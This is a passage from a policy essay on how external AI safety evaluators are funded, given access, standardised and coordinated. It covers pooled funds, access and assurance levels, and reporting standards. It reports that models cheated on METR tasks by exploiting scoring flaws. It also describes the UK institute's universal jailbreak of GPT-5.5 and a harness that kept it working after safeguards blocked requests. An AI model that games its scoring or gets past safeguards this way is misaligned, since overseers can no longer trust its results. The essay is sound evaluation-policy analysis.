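The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes competition instead. Under the plan in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set safety standards, licensed organisations would compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and developers could opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. California's governor has signed two bills based on this idea, and two members of Congress have introduced a federal one. Licensing may keep out the worst verifiers, but if developers can choose among the rest,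 the more lenient ones may still win the most customers.

### The argument for a pool

The case for a pool runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer that picks and pays its evaluators can favour lenient ones.
2. Evaluators that want more work are therefore tempted to be lenient.
3. If a fund picks and pays them, leniency no longer wins them work.
4. A fund that sees what everyone is working on can also pay someone to examine neglected risks.

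Developers can favour lenient evaluators because they alone decide whom they hire, but it is less clear whether they do. A developer that wants the public to believe a result has reason to choose a respected critic. OpenAI's four assessors, for example, include METR and Apollo, neither of which is known for leniency. A developer that only needs an evaluator's signature to satisfy a customer or a law has less reason to choose such a critic.

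Developers can also gain from evaluator shopping, which means asking several evaluators and using only the most favourable answer. This works even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer's case for a model's safety has a serious flaw, and each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing it. A single evaluator will approve the case 30% of the time. If the developer privately asks k evaluators, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one approves is

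1 − (1 − 0.3)^k

With three evaluators this is about 66%. The developer can then publish the approval and keep quiet about the rest.

Shopping for evaluators is easier when a developer can commission work in private and block its publication. Announcing every evaluation before it starts and letting every evaluator publish its conclusion would be enough to stop this without a pool. The embedded engagements of 2026 come close, since the companies named the evaluators in advance and most of the evaluators can publish without permission.

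### Do evaluators bend to win customers?

Some evidence comes from the credit-rating industry, where a company that sells bonds pays agencies to judge how likely it is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, until Fitch became a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines ratings of American companies from 1995 to 2006. Fitch gained more market share in some industries than in others, so the paper compares the two older agencies' work in industries where competition had grown a lot with their work where it had grown little.

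The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch was stronger. Their ratings there also corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded and were worse at predicting which companies would default. We would expect this if agencies became more generous for fear of losing clients.

But Fitch's growth was not random, and the industries where it did well may have differed in other ways. When Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) accounted for unobserved differences between industries, they found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings. The credit-rating evidence is therefore a reason to worry that evaluators become lenient when developers can choose among many competing ones, but it is not proof.

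### The Gujarat experiment

Much better evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results. Gujarat already required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

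The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants went on as before. The other 233 got a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

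Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical plant from the middle of the ranking to cleaner than about 58% of plants. Some auditing firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

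The experiment can't isolate the effect of central payment, because every plant in the treatment group received all the changes together. The incentives, though, suggest fairly clearly that the other changes were responsible for the results.

If a central pool had paid the auditors but each plant had still chosen its own, a lenient auditor would have won just as many clients. Random assignment removes this reward for leniency, and back-checks make a false report risky. Central payment probably helps mostly by making the other changes possible, since a plant is unlikely to pay willingly for an auditor it did not choose.

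The lesson about who picks the auditor should apply to AI better than the numbers do. Gujarat had many auditors who could take the same measurements, so random assignment was easy. Only a few groups can test a model's knowledge of virology, and choosing at random between two of them changes little. Back-checks are also harder for AI, because a technician can return to the same chimney, but a model may have changed since it was first tested.

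### Money and access

Pooled funding would remove the financial tie between developer and evaluator, but METR and Transluce have already operated largely without developer fees. They still need developers to give them access, regardless of who funds them.

Money alone does not solve this problem, even for a government. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, one that gets around the safeguards on a whole class of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before its public release. Despite its independent funding and expertise, the institute had to rely on OpenAI to answer the most important question, whether the fix worked.

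A developer could pay into a pool and still refuse to admit the evaluator the fund chose, so a pool should require more than money from its contributors. Each could promise in advance to admit any qualified evaluator the fund assigned, on terms set before anyone knew who it would be. It would then be harder for a developer to punish a critical evaluator by refusing to admit it, because the developer would be publicly breaking an agreement.

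Regulation can also make it tolerable for clients to pay their auditors. Enron's financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from the company in consulting fees. After Enron collapsed, the United States restricted such consulting and created a board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay their own financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such inspection might achieve much of what a pool would, and the two would work well together.

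### Why a pool does not stop duplication by itself

Pooled funding simplifies payment. If four developers each pay six evaluators separately, they need 24 payment contracts. With a pooled fund, they need ten, one for each developer and one for each evaluator. But every evaluator still has to negotiate access with every developer it examines, and the fund reduces that work only if it also negotiates common access terms.

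A pool also doesn't change what evaluators work on. Suppose a fund has $12 million and receives six applications for $3 million each: three to test for deception, two for hacking and one for biological weapons. It scores each on its merits and funds the best four, which are the three on deception and one on hacking. Every grant may be sensible, but the fund has paid for three similar projects and left out biological weapons. Nobody applied to test the developer's monitoring system, so that remains a coverage gap.

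A fund that assigned work would start by listing the risks and systems it wanted examined. It might pay for one study of deception and a second that tried to replicate it with a different method, then spend the other $6 million on biological weapons and the monitoring system. To do this well, it would need to know what governments and self-funded evaluators were already doing. It would also need staff who could tell a useful replication from needless duplication, because a fund under pressure to save money could easily cut the second deception study.

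### Capture and blind spots

One danger is that the contributors will control the fund. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that putting a charity between a company and its evaluator removes the company's influence. He traces financial and staffing links among AI companies, their wealthy investors, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, Page Hedley worked for OpenAI and then for a philanthropic funder before co-founding Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman counts among the supposedly independent groups. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures".

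Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a finding, and he says his point is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. But outside evaluations exist in large part to give the public an assessment it can trust, so the appearance of influence matters too. He quotes METR's own test, under which a conflict of interest exists if a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

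Foundations can have the same difficulty. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later valued the stake at $500 million, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The writer Kevin Bass has alleged that such holdings compromise METR, a claim that Protos reported without checking. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That answers a charge of personal enrichment, but the foundation will still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

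A pool can limit its contributors' influence by collecting several years' money in advance and giving them no vote on evaluators or grants. But if one company provides $50 million of a $150 million fund, its threat to leave will still worry the administrators, even if it has no seat on the board. Money from governments and foundations would weaken that threat.

A single fund may also have a single set of blind spots, because people who share a view of which risks matter most are likely to fund the same kinds of work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a similar complaint about existing donors, who send money through different intermediaries to many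 of the same organisations.

A single pool could make this worse by replacing several donors with one committee. Two or three funds with different advisers would preserve more variety, though with some duplication. Alternatively, one fund could set aside part of its money for proposals that its main committee rejected but an outside panel liked. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, think grants encourage replication and experimental approaches but give the funder less control over quality. Losing some control seems worth it if nobody would otherwise fund an unfashionable test.

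### Speed

Grant committees often take months to decide, but SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra. If a fund took applications only after a developer finished a model, its grants would come too late for testing before release.

A pooled fund could pay evaluators a yearly retainer to be ready, and let a small staff assign urgent jobs without a committee. It could also award grants quickly. Fast Grants, a private scheme for COVID-19 research that began in 2020, initially promised decisions within 48 hours. An ordinary grant round may be quick enough for embedded engagements, which last for months and which developers plan in advance.

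### Developers who do not pay

If evaluations prevent a disaster that would turn the public against AI, every developer benefits, including those that didn't help pay for the evaluations. Suppose each dollar the fund spends is worth 40 cents to each of six developers. Together they gain $2.40, so the spending is worthwhile for the industry. But the company that gave the dollar gets back only 40 cents, so it would do better to let the other five pay. A voluntary fund has this problem whenever a dollar of spending is worth less than a dollar to each contributor but more than a dollar to all of them together.

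Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had established relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been more variable. If only the first two paid into a fund, the most careful companies would bear the cost. The evaluators it paid for could test the other companies' public models through ordinary accounts, but not the models those companies used internally.

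A compulsory levy solves the payment problem most directly. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing. Governments could also refuse to buy AI from companies without an accepted audit, which would give developers a commercial reason to join. Both require political support. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and asks each company to find its own evaluator, so it does little to stop free riding.

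### Competition law

Competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rival companies. Even cooperation that would probably be legal may look risky to a developer's lawyers. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from working together on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what was allowed. Also that year, American regulators withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had recognised that such collaboration may benefit consumers.

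Felstead discusses four main concerns: agreements to restrict output, fix prices, or divide markets, and the sharing of commercially sensitive information. Each could arise in a badly designed fund. Contributors might agree on the most they would pay evaluators, which would be price fixing by buyers. They might learn about a rival's unreleased model from an evaluator's report, or work out the rival's spending from its contribution. If they agreed to hold back any model that failed the fund's tests, regulators could see that as restricting output.

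Most of these problems have practical solutions. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, partly to address them. The nonprofit could negotiate fees without the contributors, keep their spending figures confidential, and send an unredacted report only to the developer concerned and to people who don't work for its rivals. Each developer could decide for itself what to do about a bad result. An agreement to delay releases together is legally much riskier, and a fund that only pays for evaluations doesn't need one.

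## Shared protocols and reporting standards

A pooled fund can pay every evaluator under the same rules, but each evaluator would still have to negotiate its own access, and readers would still have to compare results from different tests. A harmonised protocol, a common procedure that several evaluators follow, could help with both problems. Evaluators and developers could harmonise four things:

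- access terms, which fix what an evaluator may see, how long it has and what it may publish
- test procedure, meaning the tasks, the software around the model and the scoring
- report format, which determines what readers learn about a test
- level of assurance, a label for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves

Evaluators can standardize contracts, tests and reports separately, so two evaluators could sign identical contracts and run completely different tests. There are good reasons for this arrangement. Shared contracts save time and shared report formats help readers, but shared tests may lead every evaluator to look for the same problems.

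### Access terms

The best-known standard for access is AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the standard's first version to December 2025 and lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, as lead author. The forum planned to release AEF-1 at its launch event, and the event page listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce. The standard is therefore largely the evaluators' own view of what they need.

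AEF-1 requires evaluators to have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026). The standard also covers recusal and payment that depends on results, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026).

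Evaluators have adopted AEF-1 more visibly than developers have. SecureBio says it follows the standard. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. This is a weaker commitment, because Transluce could report that its access fell short of the standard.

An evaluator can't implement such a standard alone. SecureBio's rules don't let developers redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. But SecureBio is in Anthropic's first tier, which needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The two rules are compatible only if Anthropic never withholds approval to suppress a bad result, and SecureBio has no obvious way to ensure that.

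The forum's open letter on embedded evaluators has the same weakness. It adds conditions for outsiders who work inside a company, but its signatures don't bind any developer.

In September 2026, OpenAI published its own principles for assessors and four areas it wants them to examine. One area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. Assessors would judge whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles give the developer time to fix problems before publication and allow it to request redactions. OpenAI has since written the right to request redactions into its agreements with Apollo and Transluce.

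It is reasonable to give a developer time to fix a problem before publishing a finding that would help attackers, and security researchers commonly wait for a fix. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that staff ignored the company's own safety case, because no attacker can exploit that.

AEF-1 does not specify what "sufficient" access means for a particular test. Charnock and colleagues try to make such terms more precise by separating three aspects of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what it learns about the model, and how much time it has. They then propose three levels of access and match them to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

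| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching term in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of internals, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
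| AL3 | White-box: full view of internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

The higher levels make it less likely that an evaluator will miss a dangerous capability, but they also expose more secrets. Even the word probabilities available at AL2 can let a skilled outsider work out some of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues think that technical controls and practices from other industries can probably manage this risk.

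Real engagements don't always fit a single access level. Transluce will have six weeks at OpenAI, far more than the few days that outside testers often get. It will read internal evaluations and safety-case documents, which seems to meet AL2's standard of substantial information. But its published terms mention only models' outputs and chains of thought, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access. A single label would either overstate Transluce's access to the models or understate its information about them, so reporting time, information and model access separately would be clearer.

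Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to use the labels AL1 to AL3. Anthropic has its own three tiers, which also govern the right to publish. METR is in the third tier, but its access doesn't amount to AL3 because it can't see model architecture. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, also wants to harmonise access tiers and the terms for them, which would be useful because two three-level schemes already exist.

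The European Union could impose common terms by law, at least for its own evaluations. Its AI Act refers to access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules would specify that this includes model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees, according to Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed the draft. These powers would belong to the European Commission, so METR or Apollo would not automatically benefit.

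### Test procedure

An AI agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier work and kept what mattered. Scores also depend on how many tokens the agent is allowed to use. When the UK institute raised the limit in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

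OpenAI therefore recommends choosing the set-up to match the claim:

- To show what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably build.
- To show that one model is better than another, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance.
- To show that safeguards work, it should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could afford.

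The UK institute's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into the conversation and kept it working after the safeguards had blocked a request. A fixed list of hostile prompts would probably have missed how severe the attack could become.

No single procedure can suit every evaluation. A standard harness, for example, makes two models easier to compare but can make both look less capable than they are.

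*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the government testers in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing results. Whether to fix the prompts and settings depends on the question. Evaluators should hold a prompt constant if they want to know how well it works. But if they want to know the most each model can do, a prompt that suits one model may be a poor measure of another.

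Both documents leave out much of what embedded evaluators do. The network's guidance excludes red-teaming and tests of a model's inclinations, and leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents. OpenAI says it has not tried to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. So Apollo, METR and Transluce have few agreed procedures for the questions they are asking at OpenAI.

OpenAI has begun to apply its own guidance. It asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, and it advises them on how to get the best performance from a model. METR and Apollo have also had access to reasoning traces in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5.

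### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. For example, the model sometimes exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

A scoring rule can matter a great deal. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes eight honestly, fails six and cheats on six.

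| Treatment of the six cheating attempts | Success rate | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 8 of 14 (57%) | About 26 hours |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | About 68 hours |

The last column assumes that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. If the model succeeds on tasks of length t with odds o, its horizon h is then

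h = t × o^1.71

At a 40% success rate on 16-hour tasks, the odds of success are 2 to 3. Tasks half as long would have even odds, so the horizon is 8 hours. At a 70% success rate the odds are 7 to 3, and the tasks would have to double in length a little more than twice before the odds were even. Raising the success rate from 40% to 70% therefore makes the horizon more than eight times as long.

METR's lowest figure must come from counting cheating as failure and its highest from counting it as success. The middle figure presumably excludes cheating attempts. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly but found a quicker way. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts is accurate only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others,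 but it may have cheated because they were too hard.

An earlier model had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 hours after human reviewers rejected successful attempts that involved cheating.

If one evaluator had reported 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and another 270, readers might have thought that the two disagreed about the model, or that OpenAI had greatly improved it between the tests. Requiring every evaluator to count cheating as failure would prevent this confusion, but it would also hide how much the estimates depend on that rule, which is probably the most important thing to know about them. Publishing all three figures, with the number of cheating attempts, is more informative than agreeing on one.

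### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tried running the same tests together through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's first exercise, that same month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. Even small differences in method affected the results.

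In the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore led tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The participants shared a set of prompts, but they had to translate them and judge the answers in each language. This limits how far anyone can standardise such a test. A translated question may be easier or more suspicious than the original, and speakers of two languages may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. A third exercise, later in 2025, extended the joint work to AI agents, with tests for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

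These exercises were useful for finding out where methods differ. They are less useful as a guide to coordinating several evaluators at one developer, because the institutes set out to work together and tested models whose weights anyone could download. The institutes didn't have to negotiate access to an unreleased model or keep their results from each other.

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, summarises a 2025 meeting in San Diego. Members agreed that evaluators should state their objective in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and describe each evaluation separately. They thought report templates help but did not agree on how flexible templates should be. They also left open how much evaluators should reveal about dangerous capabilities.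 According to AISI, the UK institute, Canada's institute later argued for openness about methods combined with "selective disclosure", which would keep back details such as weapons-related test questions and jailbreaks.

### Report format

STREAM is the leading proposal for reports on dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers can use it to write their reports, and outsiders to grade them.

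A report that meets the standard describes the threat each test relates to, states the score that would show or rule out a worrying capability, and includes an example question. It gives the number of questions and explains how the evaluator graded the answers. It identifies the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to draw out its abilities. It also gives the spread of results over repeated runs and either compares the results with human performance or explains why there is no comparison.

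The requirements for interpreting results are the most unusual. The developer should say what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, predict how models will perform in the near future, and state how long its staff had to consider the results before release. It should also report notable disagreements over what the results mean, so a system card that followed this rule would have to describe a notable dispute between two evaluators.

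Some of these details could help someone build a weapon. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving such details out of the public report and showing them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would add a statement to the report. This third party resembles the common recipient that could compare full and redacted reports, but it would see only the withheld details of particular tests.

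STREAM's criteria cover only how well a report describes a test, so a perfect description of a useless test could get full marks. Readers would at least have the information to see that the test was useless, which they often lack now.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published information lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both published results for the same thing, outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and developers none.

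Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one organisation, so readers could rarely check one source against another. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That sample is small and may be unrepresentative, since people tend to repeat tests on popular models or when they doubt a result. The data also come from public reports, so they are weak evidence about confidential work inside a developer. Even so, disagreement seems common enough to justify some suspicion of a single published score.

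STREAM addresses this problem, but only if people use it. Reuel and colleagues compare it with more than a dozen other reporting schemes and tools, and find that most of the schemes remain proposals. They attribute this to the work of filling in forms by hand, which often duplicates what a developer has already written in its system card. STREAM includes a three-page template to reduce this work. Evaluation Cards go further by collecting much of the information automatically from existing databases, and they allow incomplete records.

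### Levels of assurance

Two well-written audit reports can deserve very different levels of trust if one auditor checked the company's records and the other accepted the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show this difference.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

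Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour by its agents. At a low level of assurance, an auditor might review the developer's own test of the monitor. At a higher level, the auditor might choose the records and repeat the test. At the highest, the auditor would also have to establish that the developer hadn't hidden any agents or altered their records. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably at a company with very large computing systems. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

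In their view, every frontier developer should start at AAL-1, and the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. None of the engagements that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 seems to carry an official level. METR's work at Anthropic may come close to AAL-2, because METR has broad access and examines the company's practices as well as its models. Transluce's pilot, which covers one set of evaluations, looks more like AAL-1.

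Such judgements are easy to dispute, and a company would have an incentive to claim the higher level. The labels will have limited use until an independent body can decide who has earned them. Brundage and colleagues want a program to accredit auditors, and want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, an AAL-2 audit of a monitoring system would provide little evidence about the system that replaced it a month later.

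Assurance levels and access levels have similar names but measure different things. An evaluator could have AL3 access to a model for two days and still produce an audit that deserves little confidence.

### How harmonisation could go wrong

Common access terms have few drawbacks if they leave evaluators free to negotiate for more. As Charnock and colleagues point out, they should also shorten negotiations, and so reduce the developer's set-up costs. The serious objections concern common tests, low minimums and who writes the rules.

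If every evaluator uses the same tests, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and each additional evaluator will add less. A developer can also train its models to do well on tests it knows, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions may appear on web pages it uses for training. Scores then rise without a matching improvement in the model's abilities or safety.

The usual defence against gaming is to keep some questions private, as SecureBio does, though this can't make a test measure the right thing. Dave and colleagues tried this defence in a simulation of six AI companies, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, AI models played the companies' strategists, the regulator and the investors. Keeping benchmarks private usually brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction, but it widened the gap on a few benchmarks.

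Dave and colleagues rightly present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast, since they chose many of its rules themselves. Customer satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a model can help with a biological weapon. But their result is a good reason not to treat a secret common benchmark as a complete solution.

A common minimum could also become the most that any developer offers. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's term "best practice", and a developer could use this to defend giving evaluators little more than a connection to the model. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. But current practice is often so poor that even a modest minimum would improve it. For evaluators who get as little time as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, the lack of a minimum is a more immediate problem than the risk of developers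 treating one as a maximum.

The risk is smaller if the minimum rises with the stakes, as it does in both sets of levels. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide which level applies, because a company that wants to release a model next week is badly placed to judge whether the model is a "step change".

Developers already have considerable influence over the rules. In 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, was drafting a general standard for testing AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and pointed NIST to its own reports, including the one on third-party assessments. OpenAI hopes its own guidance will inform national and international standards. Google supported RUSI's work on access tiers, although RUSI notes that the paper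 doesn't necessarily represent Google's views.

Much of what developers suggest is sensible, and they know things about testing their models that few outsiders do. But details that look neutral could favor their own models. For example, OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible common harness for comparing programming agents from different companies. Anyone can inspect the code, and a fixed harness makes comparison easier. But OpenAI's models have presumably had more training with Codex than Anthropic's have, so they might do better for that reason alone. Using a fixed set of several harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, would be fairer.

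Evaluators have interests too. They wrote AEF-1, and staff of METR and SecureBio helped write STREAM, so it isn't surprising that both standards call for developers to share more. A public body could weigh evaluators' demands against developers'. The EU's AI Office has started on part of this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent external evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have.

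### Common reports, different tests

Evaluators can avoid most of these dangers by reporting in a common format while choosing their own methods. Apollo could look for deception using artificial scenarios, and METR could use records of real training. Each would still state which model it tested, what access and how much time it had, how it scored cheating, and what result would have changed its conclusion. Readers could then tell whether two findings conflict or answer different questions.

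Describing two methods doesn't make their results comparable. Suppose evaluator A finds that a model completes 60% of A's hacking tasks, while evaluator B finds that it completes 40% of B's. B's tasks may be harder, or B's harness may limit the model's performance. Full reports would describe both the tasks and the harnesses, but wouldn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

A small set of shared tasks could help show whether two evaluators' results differ because of their harnesses or their tasks. Suppose evaluators A and B both run the same 50 tasks in addition to their own. If the model completes 55% with A's harness and 54% with B's, the harnesses are probably about equally good and the difference comes from the evaluators' own tasks. If it completes 55% with A's and only 35% with B's, B should look for a fault in its harness before publishing. The shared tasks would take up a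 small part of each evaluator's time, so the two could still investigate different areas. They would have to keep the shared tasks private and replace them regularly, or developers might train on them. OpenAI's request for a Codex baseline similarly sets a common starting point and leaves evaluators free to do more.

Shared tasks work best for capabilities that produce a score. They would be much harder to find for Transluce's question about whether OpenAI's own evaluations are any good, or for what METR learns from talking to Anthropic's staff. For such work, evaluators can still use a common report to record the evidence, the limits on access and the strength of the conclusion, but readers will have to rely more on the evaluator's judgement.

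A common format can't override a contract like Transluce's, which rules out publishing results on internal-only models. A template could still require the words "withheld at the developer's request" in place of a result, so that readers would know it is missing and why. For this to work, the access terms would have to guarantee the evaluator's right to publish which kinds of system it examined, how long it had, what access the developer refused, and whether redactions changed its conclusions. Transluce's agreement already lets it disclose the last two. Developers could give every evaluator the same right without revealing anything about how their models work.

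## Who divides the work among evaluators

Common reports make findings easier to compare, but somebody has to decide beforehand which evaluator examines what. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide this themselves. Accountants and nuclear inspectors divide their work in other ways, and researchers have proposed further arrangements for AI. The arrangements differ in who assigns the tasks, who sees all the results and who is responsible for the overall conclusion.

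| Arrangement | Who assigns tasks | Who sees all results | Who answers for the whole | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer assigns | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the developer | OpenAI's four assessors |
| Joint auditors | The auditors, by agreement | Both auditors | Both, in one signed opinion | French company accounts |
| Lead evaluator | The lead | The lead | The lead | Audits of multinational groups |
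| Public hub | A government body | That body | That body | None yet for frontier AI |
| Consortium | Staff or committees acting for the members | Depends on its rules | Its governing board, if anyone | A 2023 proposal |

A pooled fund could also assign tasks, though someone would still have to read the results together.

Someone has to be responsible for the overall assessment because several accurate reports can together leave a false impression. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole company. Apollo, METR and Transluce could each answer its own question about OpenAI correctly, and a reader might still conclude that outsiders had found the company's safety work sound, even though none of them had said so or had the access to find out.

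### When one evaluator can rely on another

Dividing the work saves effort only if people accept the results of tests they did not run. An evaluator or authority relies on another when it uses the other's finding in place of its own test. For example, Apollo would be relying on Transluce if it accepted Transluce's judgement of OpenAI's deception tests instead of examining them itself, but not if it read Transluce's report for ideas and then ran its own tests.

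Suppose an evaluator's own test would cost c. Let p be the probability that the existing finding is wrong, d the chance that the new test would reveal the mistake, and L the loss from acting on it. Reliance makes sense when

c > p × d × L

In a made-up case, a new test costs $50,000, the existing finding has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the test would catch a mistake 60% of the time. If acting on a mistake would cost $1 million, the test is worth $30,000, so the evaluator should rely on the existing finding. At $100 million, the test is worth $3 million and the evaluator should run it.

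A low d is a poor reason to trust the first finding. If the second evaluator would use the same benchmark and software as the first, d might be only 10%, and the second evaluator should look for a different test instead.

Before estimating p, an evaluator relying on an earlier test needs to know that the test addressed the same question about the same version of the model, and that the people who ran it were competent and free to report what they found. Checking a sample of the earlier results also helps. Suppose Transluce has classified 500 transcripts as honest or deceptive, and Apollo reclassifies a random sample of 50. If 5% of the original labels are wrong, the sample has a more than 90% chance of including at least one wrong label, and Apollo does only a tenth of the work. Apollo must still be able to recognise that the label is wrong, and the check can't reveal a problem in transcripts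 that OpenAI never provided.

Evaluators should disclose when they rely on each other's findings, because readers may otherwise count one finding several times. If METR and Apollo both repeated Transluce's conclusion that OpenAI's tests catch deception, three respected organisations would appear to agree even though only Transluce had examined the tests.

### The developer assigns the work

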